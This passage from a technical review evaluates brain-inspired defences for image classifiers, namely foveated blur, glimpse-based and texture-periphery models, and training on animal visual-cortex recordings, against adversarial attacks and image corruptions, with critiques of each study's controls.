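R-Blur improves accuracy on corrupted images by 5.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by almost 10. The corruption tests left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both itself. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount and protects far better against attacks, but R-Blur is 4.8 points more accurate on corrupted images and 7.1 points more accurate on those from Ecoset.

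Reddy and colleagues' retinal resampling method was retested with gaze-based fixations. On ImageNet it does no better than five random views, with scores within a fraction of a point, so uneven sampling seems to add little robustness with 1,000 categories. Averaging also adds little on its own, so most of R-Blur's 17.2% must come from something else.

### Noise explains much of R-Blur's gain

Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one at a time on Ecoset-10, with attacks at 2/255. Training noise mattered most, followed by the uneven blur and then the use of several fixations. The loss of colour in the periphery contributed only a little. Noise also contributed most of the gain in adversarial robustness from the VOneBlock.

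A uniform blur in place of the foveated one barely improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy. However, this uniform blur was too strong for the test to show that the fovea matters. Its σ was 10.5 pixels, enough to remove over 99% of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. In a separate test, raising the factor in R-Blur's formula above 0.01 made little difference. At 0.01, the blur in a 224-pixel image never exceeds about 2 pixels, so a uniform blur of one or two pixels would be a fairer comparison.

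Comparing R-Blur with a defence that uses only noise gives better evidence that R-Blur adds something beyond noise. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, here 100,000, and uses a statistical test to find a distance within which no perturbation should change the answer. Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends at least that far. Shah and Raj trained one network on noisy images and another on noisy images with R-Blur, both with a noise standard deviation of 0.125.

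When the test used the same amount of noise as training, the noise-only network had slightly higher certified accuracy than R-Blur. With twice as much noise, R-Blur was more than 10 points better on ImageNet at an L2 distance of about 1. Even without noise in training, R-Blur achieved more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise. Blur and colour loss therefore help, although these tests used only 200 images per dataset and did not compare foveated blur with mild uniform blur.

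In the ordinary attack tests, Shah and Raj computed the fixations from the clean image and kept them unchanged during the attack. A deployed system would have only the perturbed image, so an attacker might also be able to move the fixations somewhere unhelpful, which these tests did not cover.

Choosing better fixation points could recover some of the lost clean accuracy. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 points when Shah and Raj counted an image as correct if R-Blur classified it correctly from any of 49 fixation points. This is an optimistic bound, since 49 attempts give the network more chances to be right by luck.

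### Do several glimpses protect a network?

Some models process a few crops of an image instead of gradually reducing its resolution away from the centre. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two of them on ImageNet. GFNet processes the whole image shrunk to 96 × 96 pixels, then up to three 96 × 96 crops selected by a trained module. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a window around each one until it encloses an object, and classifies the most promising window.

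Mukherjee and colleagues used transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on a different network and hopes it also fools the target. They ran ten steps of PGD on a ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255. On the resulting images, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 31.5%, FALcon 49.8% and GFNet 57.8%.

Lower resolution accounts for much of GFNet's advantage. When Mukherjee and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 96 × 96, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 46.0%, even though shrinking lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 52.4%. When they computed the attack on the small images instead, accuracy fell to 13.2% for ResNet-50 and 34.4% for GFNet. Part of the remaining difference may come from training, because GFNet was trained on small inputs and the ResNet-50 was not.

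FALcon's gain is easier to attribute to choosing a window, because its classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 that was not retrained. Mukherjee and colleagues show that a perturbation makes the prediction wrong when FALcon starts from some points but not others. But cropping and resizing also shift the perturbation relative to the pixels it was designed for, so a random crop would be a useful control.

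The later version of *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* reports that using several fixations also improved performance by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for ordinary networks. This test involves no attacker, so a weak attack can't explain the gain.

For adversarial robustness, transfer attacks are a weak test, because the attacker does not know that the target uses glimpses. A better-informed attacker could optimize one perturbation for all of them:

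maximize Σₖ L(Tₖ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where Tₖ produces the view from fixation k. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites earlier work in which attackers did something similar, producing perturbations that survived changes of scale, position and viewpoint.

A network can also choose where to look next based on what it has already seen. In *Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a recurrent network that learns where to fixate and accumulates information across fixations. They compared three types of glimpse: a single crop, two crops at different resolutions, and a retina-like version with both blur and uneven sampling. This comparison helps separate the effect of the fovea from the effect of looking several times. They attribute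 the gain in adversarial robustness to both retinal sampling and recurrent processing, and found that the network could correct some errors by taking more glimpses.

### Selecting patches in a transformer

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) is designed to get the benefit of several fixations in a single pass. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) started with DeiT, a standard vision transformer that represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every block of layers, FDT combines information about each patch at three scales, then either selects its token for processing or passes it unchanged to the next block. A term in the training loss pushes the share of selected tokens towards a chosen budget.

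Despite its name, the model has no fovea in the usual sense. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it combines scales in the same way at every location and does not lose detail farther from the centre.

They report an average improvement of 27% over DeiT across attacks. This is a relative gain, from a mean accuracy of 26.3% to 33.3% (7 percentage points) on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The mean includes a test with ordinary random noise. On the 12 attacks alone, mean accuracy is 22.3% for DeiT and 29.7% for FDT. The table shows a few of the tests, with FDT selecting either about half of the tokens or all of them.

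| Test | DeiT | FDT, half | FDT, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step, 8/255 | 40.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| APGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps, 8/255 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Mean of all 13 tests | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% |

Nine of the attacks used a large budget of 8/255 but took only one to ten steps, and Akkaya and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack. The mean accuracy across attacks overstates FDT's robustness, because an attacker can choose the most effective one. FDT's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 3.1%.

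The advantage under APGD disappears when FDT keeps all its tokens, which suggests that token selection causes it. But selection is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the attack has no information about how changing a pixel would change the selection. Akkaya and colleagues used a differentiable substitute for this decision in training, but not when they computed the attacks. Computing the attacks with that substitute would help show whether selection filters out the perturbation or only masks the gradient.

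Selecting half the tokens saves about 35% of the computation but doesn't help with common corruptions. DeiT scored 56.0% on these, compared with 57.8% for FDT with half its tokens and 62.9% for FDT with all of them. Clean accuracy followed the same order, at 80.9%, 81.9% and 84.5%. The extra convolutions that combine the three scales therefore seem to help more here than ignoring parts of the image.

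## Do texture-like summaries of the periphery help with occlusion and clutter?

Networks given images with a texture-like periphery handle occlusion better than networks given images with a blurred one, but only about as well as networks given undistorted images. There is no good evidence that a texture-like periphery helps with clutter, and the theory behind it suggests that it should make clutter harder to handle.

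Most of the information loss in peripheral vision happens after the retina, in the visual cortex, according to *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024). Blur-based foveation instead treats peripheral vision as a loss of sharpness. The clearest sign of the cortical loss is crowding, in which a letter that people can easily read on its own in the corner of the eye becomes hard to identify when other letters are close to it, even though it is as sharp as before.

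### Statistics instead of blur

The leading explanation of peripheral vision is that the visual system divides the periphery into overlapping pooling regions, which grow with distance from the point of gaze, and keeps only summary statistics for each region. *SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) describes these as a large number of local texture statistics and says that a blur around the point of gaze is too simple a model.

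Suppose a pooling region covers four pixels in a row, with brightness 9, 9, 1, 1. A strong blur replaces them all with the average, 5. A statistical summary could also record the standard deviation, 4, which shows strong contrast. It could add the average product of neighbouring pixels' deviations from the mean, which is +5.3 here but −16 for the finer pattern 9, 1, 9, 1. However, all three statistics are the same for 1, 1, 9, 9, so the summary doesn't record which side is bright.

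Crowding follows from this. If a letter and its neighbours fall into the same region, the statistics describe the strokes but not which letter each stroke belongs to.

Researchers test such models with metamers, which are physically different images that a person cannot tell apart at a given fixation. To make one for an image x, they usually start from noise and adjust it until its statistics T match those of x:

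x′ = argmin_z ‖T(x) − T(z)‖₂.

If people looking at a fixed point can distinguish x′ from x, the model has discarded something that the visual system keeps. Otherwise, it has kept everything they could use.

### A texture transform in front of a trained network

Deza and Konkle (2021), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, tested what a texture-like periphery does to a network that learns from it. Their system has two stages,

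S(I) = g(f(I)),

where f is a fixed transform of the image I and g is a CNN trained on the result.

The transform first encodes the image as the features of a pretrained CNN and divides these into pooling regions around the centre of the image. For each region i, it mixes the original features cᵢ with a texture version tᵢ, which is noise shaped to have similar statistics:

mᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)cᵢ + αᵢtᵢ.

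A decoder then turns the mixed features back into an image. The image stays intact in the fovea, but its shapes become more scrambled farther out.

Deza and Konkle tested an exaggerated version of the theory, deliberately making the distortions stronger than those in human metamers. They made the pooling regions widen by 0.4 degrees per degree of eccentricity, so a region 10 degrees from the centre is about 4 degrees wide. In the experiments they cite, people could tell a transformed image from the original once this rate exceeded roughly 0.2 to 0.24.

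They compared four kinds of input:

- The texture version uses the transform just described.
- The reference version passes through the same encoder and decoder with every αᵢ set to 0, so it has no texture distortion.
- The foveated-blur version keeps the same sharp centre but blurs each ring around it.
- The uniform-blur version blurs the whole image with a standard deviation of 3.5 pixels.

For each kind of input, ten AlexNets and ten ResNet18s learned to recognize 20 types of scene, such as kitchens and bridges, from 4,500 training images per scene type. On unoccluded images, the texture networks were about as accurate as the reference networks and more accurate than both blurred versions.

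Deza and Konkle wanted the blurred images to contain as much information as the texture images, so they matched the two on SSIM, a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure. By other measures, the two match only partially.

| Difference from the reference image | Texture | Foveated blur | Uniform blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (1 means identical) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mean squared error (0 means identical) | 977 | 507 | 459 |
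| LPIPS (0 means identical) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DISTS (0 means identical) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The texture images differ more from the reference pixel by pixel, but less on LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images through the features of a trained CNN. The texture transform also operates on CNN features, so it may preserve the information another CNN uses better than a blur with the same SSIM does. Part of the texture networks' advantage could come from this and have little to do with human vision.

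### What the occlusion tests show

Deza and Konkle covered growing parts of the test images. Some masks advanced from the left or the top. A grey square over the centre imitated a scotoma, a blind spot in the middle of the visual field, and a grey border imitated the loss of peripheral vision in glaucoma. The square came in eight sizes, and the border covered matching areas.

As the covered area grew, the texture networks performed about as well as the reference networks, whether the center or the periphery was covered. Both blurred versions did far worse. A texture-like periphery therefore avoided the harm caused by blur, but it did not clearly improve robustness.

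Deza and Konkle call the reference an upper bound because its images contain the most information. But discarding information can make a network more robust, as low-pass filtering can against noise. The texture networks could therefore in principle have been more robust to occlusion than the reference, but they weren't.

The test with the grey border also helps explain why blur did badly. The centre of the image is identical in the reference, texture and foveated-blur versions, so once the border covers everything else, all three types of network receive the same pixels. Any remaining difference between them must come from training. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so a network trained on images that are mostly blurred will tend to learn filters for coarse patterns, which make little use of the detail in the centre.

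Tests with filtered images support this. The texture and reference networks were better at recognizing scenes from fine detail alone, and the blur networks were better with coarse structure alone. Relying on coarse structure also has advantages. The foveated-blur networks generalized best to the other versions' images, by about 10%, while the texture networks failed on blurred ones. The blurred front end would therefore be a better choice for blurry photographs.

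All these masks were applied after the first stage, so the test is quite different from real occlusion. When a parked van hides part of a street, the van is already in the image that reaches the eye. Pooling regions along its edge would mix statistics from the van and the street, and the transform could spread the van's texture over still-visible parts of the scene. A mask added afterwards removes part of the transformed image and leaves the rest untouched.

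The experiment therefore shows how well the trained CNN performs when part of its input is missing, not how the whole system would handle a real object blocking the view. Testing the whole system would require covering part of the original image, preferably with a textured object instead of a plain grey shape, before transforming it.

### The link to adversarial robustness

The case for a connection with adversarial robustness rests mostly on a similarity between two kinds of image. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) applied the matching procedure above to an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, matching the second-to-last layer instead of texture statistics. They also made texforms, which keep an image's coarse layout and local texture statistics.

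Twelve people tried to tell these images from the originals while looking at a fixed point. In one task, they saw three images in turn in the periphery for 100 milliseconds each and picked the odd one out. In the other, they matched an image in the centre to one of two in the periphery. Images from the ordinary network looked nothing like the originals, and people distinguished them almost perfectly at every eccentricity. Images from the adversarially trained network became harder to distinguish further out and were close to metameric a little beyond 30 degrees. Performance on texforms followed nearly the same curve.

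This suggests that adversarial training and peripheral vision discard some of the same information. The matching curves are weaker evidence than they appear, because Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings so that the overall distortion resembled that of the robust network's images. They also didn't include blurred images for comparison, which people would also find harder to distinguish in the periphery. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether a network with a texture-like periphery becomes more robust.

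Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, added the texture transform to VGG-11, a CNN, and attacked it with PGD. They trained ten networks on 20 scene categories and ten on 20 object categories. The transform significantly improved adversarial accuracy for scenes but not for objects, and the improvement for scenes came without a trade-off in clean accuracy.

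The difference makes sense if texture is more useful for recognizing a forest than a chair. But the transform also adds random noise, and noise accounts for much of the adversarial gain in the VOneBlock and R-Blur. To attribute the effect to texture, researchers need to compare the transform with equally strong distortions that are not texture-like. Gant and colleagues also investigated this type of control.

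### Clutter and object detection

Object detection, where a network must locate and name the objects in a scene, is a better test of how networks handle clutter than scene classification. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues built their test from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled boxes around objects. They transformed the images with the Texture Tiling Model (TTM), a summary-statistic model that predicts human performance on many peripheral tasks.

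TTM normally uses larger pooling regions further from the point of gaze. In this dataset, the regions are the same size across the whole image, so each picture shows what would be available if everything in it were 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the point of gaze. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when boxes have the right position and category. Faster R-CNN is a widely used detector, and DINO-FocalNet was the best one tested.

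| Detector | Original images | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned on transformed images | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with them throughout | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

Some of the fall is an artefact, because the transform can shift an object within a pooling region and out of its labelled box. The comparison with people allowed for this. Ten people looked 5 to 20 degrees away from an object's position in a photograph. They saw one version with the object and one with it digitally removed, and had to say which contained it. Detectors received transformed copies of both versions and were counted as correct if they found stronger signs of any object in the copy of the intact photograph, within an enlarged area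 around the object's original position.

People reached 75% accuracy on the task more than 5 degrees further out than the detectors did. Lost information doesn't explain the gap, since five people who looked straight at the transformed images performed about as well as people viewing the originals peripherally. Training on transformed images moved Faster R-CNN's threshold outwards by nearly 5 degrees, but it helped the model find objects more than identify them. When the model was given an object's location and only had to recognize it, the version trained throughout did worse than the ordinary one. *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, an earlier workshop paper on this comparison, concludes that changing the input may not be enough and that later stages may also have to change.

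People's thresholds fell as clutter, measured by the number of labelled objects in the photograph, increased, as expected from crowding. The detectors' thresholds were not strongly related to clutter, even after training on transformed images.

This result does not show robustness to clutter, because the detectors' thresholds were low for sparse and crowded scenes alike, which leaves little room for clutter to lower them further. The analysis also covers only 24 photographs, which differed in other ways, such as the target's size and contrast. Harrington and colleagues measured clutter by counting labelled objects, but COCO leaves many objects unlabelled, and a crowded photograph can still have empty space around the target. A stronger experiment would add objects around the same target, one at a time, and compare a texture-like front end with a blurred one and an ordinary one.

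Training on the transformed images did little to improve detection under common corruptions. Average precision across 15 corruption types was 17.3 for the ordinary Faster R-CNN, 17.5 with fine-tuning, and 16.7 with training throughout. (The paper's text reports a small gain for training throughout, but its table shows a loss.) Training throughout raised the score on elastic distortion, which warps the image, from 11.9 to 15.0, but lowered it on brightness changes from 28.3 to 25.3. Scores also fell slightly on noise. TTM shifts and warps parts of an image, so the gain on elastic distortion looks like the usual benefit of training on images similar to the test images.

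### The cost of the transform

In Deza and Konkle's scene task, the texture transform reduced accuracy only slightly. In object detection, average precision on the original images fell by 0.6 points with fine-tuning and by 2.9 points with training throughout.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. The original TTM takes about six hours per image on one processor core, and the uniform version takes two to three. Even at the faster rate, one core would need about 90 to 140 years to produce the roughly 400,000 transformed training images in COCO-Periph. Once these images exist, stitching rings from them around a new fixation point takes 50 milliseconds, so researchers can vary the fixation point during training.

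Faster transforms are less well validated. Deza and Konkle's transform takes about a second per image, or a little over a day for their 100,000 images. Fridman and colleagues trained a network that imitates a TTM-like model and runs in milliseconds, but Deza and Konkle chose not to use it, partly because nobody had checked with human observers that its images were metamers.

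## How are networks trained to match recordings from animal visual cortex?

To train a network on neural recordings, researchers add a term to its loss that grows when the network's responses to a set of images differ from an animal's. Two studies of V1, one in mice and one in macaques, found that this improved accuracy on noisy images even though the networks were trained only on clean ones. Both used small greyscale images, and both got their best results when they first used a separate predictive model to remove noise from the recordings.

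Unlike a network with a VOneBlock, one trained this way keeps its ordinary architecture, and after training it runs without the recordings.

### Measuring similarity in mouse V1

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded from V1 in mice on a treadmill while showing them greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. Mice have less sophisticated vision than primates, but genetic tools let researchers record from about 8,000 of their neurons at once.

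Each recording session (a scan) used 5,100 images. The mouse saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times. The repeats show how reliable each neuron is, and Li and colleagues weighted neuron a accordingly:

w_a = σ_a / η_a.

Here σ_a measures how much the neuron's average response varies from image to image, and η_a measures how much its response varies between repeats of the same image. A neuron with σ_a = 2 and η_a = 8 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with σ_a = 8 and η_a = 2 gets a weight of 4.

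For each image i, they subtracted every neuron's mean response and scaled the resulting list of numbers to a length of 1. This gives a vector eᵢ, and the similarity between two images is

Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ.

The similarity score for two images ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when both images make the same neurons respond more than usual, as in representational similarity analysis.

Single presentations were too noisy for this, because the similarities computed from them correlated at only 0.39 with the more reliable similarities averaged over repeats. The choice of neurons mattered less, since similarities varied less between scans than between presentations.

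Li and colleagues trained a three-layer CNN to predict each neuron's response to an image. The model also received the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, so that it could separate the effects of movement from those of the image. Image similarities computed from the model's outputs had a correlation of 0.73 with those computed from neural responses averaged over repeated presentations. The researchers averaged the model's similarities over eight scans to produce a 5,000-by-5,000 table, which covers about 12.5 million distinct image pairs.

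### The similarity loss

The classifier then trains on two goals at once:

L = L_task + α L_similarity.

L_task is the usual classification loss, and α sets the strength of the regularization. For a pair of images i and j,

L_similarity = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^CNN) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^neural)]².

Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.8 in the network but 0.3 in the neural recordings. The arctanh values are 1.10 and 0.31, and their squared difference is 0.62. Training reduces this loss by making the network's responses to the two images less alike.

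The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. A network similarity of 0.95 and a neural similarity of 0.45 also differ by 0.5, but the loss is 1.81, about three times as large. The penalty is therefore especially large when the network responds almost identically to two images that V1 distinguishes.

It isn't obvious which layer of a network should correspond to V1. Li and colleagues computed similarities in five layers of a ResNet18 and combined them with learned weights that add up to 1. During training, nearly all the weight usually moved to a single layer, typically the fifth convolutional layer. The neural data therefore directly shaped only the early layers, and the later layers learned to classify from their output.

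Each training step uses a batch of labelled CIFAR images for the classification loss and a batch of image pairs from the mouse experiment for the similarity loss, so no image needs both a label and a neural recording. Processing both batches roughly doubles the training time.

### What the mouse data changed

Li and colleagues trained the network on greyscale CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the ordinary ResNet18 classified about 20% of the images correctly and the regularized one about 50%. The regularized network was only slightly less accurate on clean images. Regularization also made a ResNet34 trained on greyscale CIFAR-100 more robust to noise.

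Two control experiments replaced the neural similarities with alternatives. One kept the values in the similarity table but shuffled which pairs they belonged to. The other took its similarities from a V1-like layer of VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Both made the network more robust to noise, but neither helped as much as the mouse data.

To test adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification of each of 1,000 test images. They searched under the L∞ norm with PGD and under the L2 norm with a gradient-based attack that follows the boundary between two categories. The table shows the median perturbation sizes on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

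| Source of the similarities | Median L∞ perturbation | Median L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse V1 | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data increased the median L∞ perturbation by 36%, but from a very low starting point. A typical successful attack on even the best of these networks changed each pixel value by less than 1/255 (0.0039). With adversarial training, the median perturbation was 0.029, more than eight times that of the best of these networks.

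The shuffled table produced more than half of the L∞ gain and half of the L2 gain, although it contained no correct information about which images evoke similar responses in V1. The fair measure of what the mouse data added is therefore the increase from 0.0030 to 0.0034, about 13%.

### Predicting macaque neurons while classifying

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues trained one network both to classify images and to predict neural responses, which is known as co-training. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys saw 24,075 greyscale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each. The dataset has far fewer neurons than the mouse study's, but almost five times as many images.

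The network is a VGG-19 that splits into two branches after its fifth convolutional layer, which best predicted macaque V1 responses in earlier work. One branch contains the remaining layers and classifies the image. The other is a readout that predicts each neuron's spike count, essentially as a weighted sum of the shared features at one position in the image.

As in the mouse study, Safarani and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict the recorded responses. They then used it to predict V1 responses to all 100,000 training images in greyscale Tiny ImageNet, so each image had both a category label and a set of predicted responses.

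The combined loss is

L = L_CE/σ_c² + L_MSE/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n.

L_CE is the classification loss, and L_MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted neural responses. The network learns σ_c and σ_n during training. A larger σ reduces the weight of the corresponding task, and the logarithm terms keep both values from growing without limit.

For fixed values of the two losses, the total is lowest when σ_c² = 2L_CE and σ_n² = L_MSE. If L_CE is 2 and L_MSE is 0.5, then σ_c² is 4 and σ_n² is 0.5, so each weighted loss equals 0.5. The two tasks therefore contribute equally even when their raw losses are on different scales, and nobody has to choose a value like α by hand.

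### How much robustness could co-training add?

The neural data can shape only the layers that both tasks share. Safarani and colleagues built a comparison model, the Oracle, to see how much robust early layers could achieve on their own. They trained it on equal numbers of clean and distorted images, with the same 14 corruptions as in the test. An extra loss made the shared layers respond similarly to copies of an image with different distortions. They then froze those layers and retrained the rest of the network from scratch on clean images.

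They also tested whether a new network could acquire this robustness from responses to clean images. They fitted a readout from the Oracle's early layers to the monkey recordings, used it to generate responses to clean images, and co-trained the new network on those responses. They treat this network, MTL-Oracle, as a realistic upper bound for co-training on monkey data. Although it was trained without distorted images, it performed close to the Oracle on most corruptions.

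Co-training can therefore transfer robustness from a robust teacher. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, reports a similar result for similarity matching, using an adversarially trained network as the teacher in place of a brain. The student networks learned to classify simple artificial signals from the MNIST-1D dataset. With the smallest training set, training the students to match the teacher's similarities on clean examples raised their accuracy under attack from 45% to 62%.

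### The macaque results

The monkey data helped less than the Oracle's responses. Co-training on predicted monkey responses improved accuracy on 9 of the 14 corruptions, mostly in the noise, blur and digital groups, but brought no gain in the weather group. VOneResNet50 also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 in fog, so hand-designed models of V1 and networks trained on V1 recordings seem to share this weakness.

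The robustness score in the next table divides a network's accuracy on each corruption by the baseline's, then averages the ratios.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only (baseline) | 49.3% | 100% |
| Co-trained on recorded responses | not reported | 109% |
| Co-trained on predicted responses | 46.3% | 118% |
| Co-trained on shuffled predictions | 44.7% | 98% |

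Unlike in the mouse study, shuffled data gave no benefit. But co-training on the correctly matched predictions lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, and the 18% gain is hard to interpret because it averages ratios. Suppose accuracy rises from 5% to 8% on one corruption and falls from 30% to 27% on another. The ratios are 160% and 90%, which average to 125%, even though mean accuracy is unchanged.

Safarani and colleagues also examined what the shared layers had learned. They took a noisy image and searched for another image that produced nearly the same responses in the last shared layer, while limiting the new image's total contrast. Because of this limit, the new image mainly keeps the patterns to which the layer is most sensitive. If λ is the layer's sensitivity to a given pattern, the new image keeps roughly λ/(λ + γ) of that pattern, where γ rises as the limit gets tighter. With γ = 1,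 it keeps 90% of a pattern with λ = 9 but only 20% of one with λ = 0.25.

Reconstructions from the baseline contained much of the noise, whereas those from the co-trained network emphasized edges and object boundaries. On 70 clean photographs, the co-trained network also put more of the contrast into regions that a model of human gaze picked out as salient. Changing only the noisy image's mix of spatial frequencies did not fully reproduce the effect. Safarani and colleagues stress that the focus on salient regions is correlated with robustness and may not cause it.

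### Why a readout constrains a network less

Li and colleagues matched similarities because they considered this a tighter constraint than predicting neural responses through a linear readout. A readout can compensate for many changes in the network's features, so those changes do not affect the neural loss.

Suppose a layer has two features, measured as deviations from their means. Image A produces (1, 1) and image B produces (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. A neuron's response equals the sum of the two features, which is 2 for A and 0 for B. If the first feature is multiplied by 3 and its readout weight is divided by 3, the predicted responses are still 2 and 0, but the features become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. This rescaling would change the similarity loss but not the prediction loss.

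The change could affect robustness, because a perturbation to the first feature now has three times the effect on the classification branch. A readout can also give no weight to features that don't help predict any recorded neuron, even if the classifier relies on them, whereas similarity matching uses every feature in the layer.

Similarity matching still allows many different sets of features, because multiplying all the features by the same number or rotating them together doesn't change the similarities. Neither method directly limits how the network responds to slightly perturbed images.

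Constraining a network more tightly to match neural recordings helps only if the recordings are a good target. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* that some similarity-based methods force an entire network layer to resemble about 100 monkey neurons that cover only part of the visual field. Unreliable neurons can make the target even worse, a problem Li and colleagues reduced by recording thousands of neurons and weighting them by reliability.

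Pirlot and colleagues used a more flexible loss based on canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the network's features and a weighted sum of the neurons' responses that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of sums. In their deep version, the features and the neural responses first pass through small trainable networks, so the relationship between them can be nonlinear. The recordings came from V1 in three anaesthetized macaques shown 956 natural images and gratings.

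Their loss raised the accuracy of CORnet-Z, a simpler relative of CORnet-S, from 47.4% to 52.3% on CIFAR-100, but raised ResNet-50's only from 68.1% to 68.6%. Shuffling the neural data reduced CORnet-Z's accuracy gain by less than 0.4 points. Correctly matched data did make the network more robust to a single-step gradient attack, which is a weak test.

Shuffling may change accuracy so little because the loss is flexible. The added networks have three layers of 1,024 units, and with only 956 images they may find strong correlations even in mismatched data. No experiment here compares the three losses on the same recordings and classifier, so it is unclear which transfers the most robustness.

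### What the predictive model contributes

In both main studies, the classifier learned from V1 responses predicted by a model. Li and colleagues also tried similarities computed directly from the recordings, but did not see the same increase in accuracy on noisy images. They did not test that version against adversarial attacks. For the macaque data, recorded responses gave a robustness score of 109%, compared with 118% for predicted responses.

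Noise in the recordings is a plausible reason. In another simulation from *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a student network learned to match a robust teacher on CIFAR-10. Adding more noise to the teacher's responses shrank the student's gain in robustness and eventually eliminated it. Even recordings from a perfectly robust brain could therefore do little to make a network robust if they were too noisy.

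The macaque comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, however. The recorded responses covered only 24,000 training images, which came from outside Tiny ImageNet, while the predicted responses covered all 100,000 images the classifier trained on. Safarani and colleagues think that removing the noise and using images that better matched the classifier's both helped.

A predictive model also has biases. Li and colleagues' model is a shallow, heavily regularized CNN, so it tends to keep simple, reliable relationships between images and responses and lose anything it can't represent. Its output may represent V1 more cleanly, but it may also simplify it, and the classifier could be learning partly from that simplification.

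The shuffled controls can't separate these explanations, because both studies shuffled the predictive model's output, which scrambles what came from the neurons along with what came from the model. A more informative control would use similarities from a CNN that is as shallow and regularized as the predictive model but trained without neural data. The VGG-19 comparison comes close to this, but VGG-19 is a much deeper network trained to classify objects.

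The target may contain fairly simple information. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that similarities from the mouse model correlate at 0.83 with similarities computed directly from the images' pixels.

### Small pictures and larger recordings

The two main studies used greyscale images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, partly because the animals had seen greyscale photographs. Their results therefore provide little evidence about colour images or full-size ImageNet, on which researchers have tested the VOneBlock. The only corruption tested in the mouse study was random noise, while the macaque study covered most of the standard corruptions but no adversarial attacks.

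Models trained on larger recordings could predict neurons' responses better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* combines ten earlier studies to estimate how much recording time a model needs to explain 80% of the explainable variance in those responses. The estimates are about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. Each scan in Li and colleagues' experiment included only about 50 minutes of image viewing. The estimates are based on predicting responses to natural images similar to those used for training, so unfamiliar kinds of image could require more recording time.

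Much more data is now available. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal and 20,000 natural images. A similarity table for that many images would have about 200 million distinct pairs, 16 times as many as in the mouse study. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* reports recordings of 8,794 units in macaque V1, V2 and V4, but with only 1,000 images, or about 500,000 pairs.

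The largest effort in mice is *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026), whose team includes several researchers from the two original studies. They trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Predictions kept improving with more data, but making the models larger soon stopped helping. A denoising model may therefore benefit more from additional recordings than from a bigger network.

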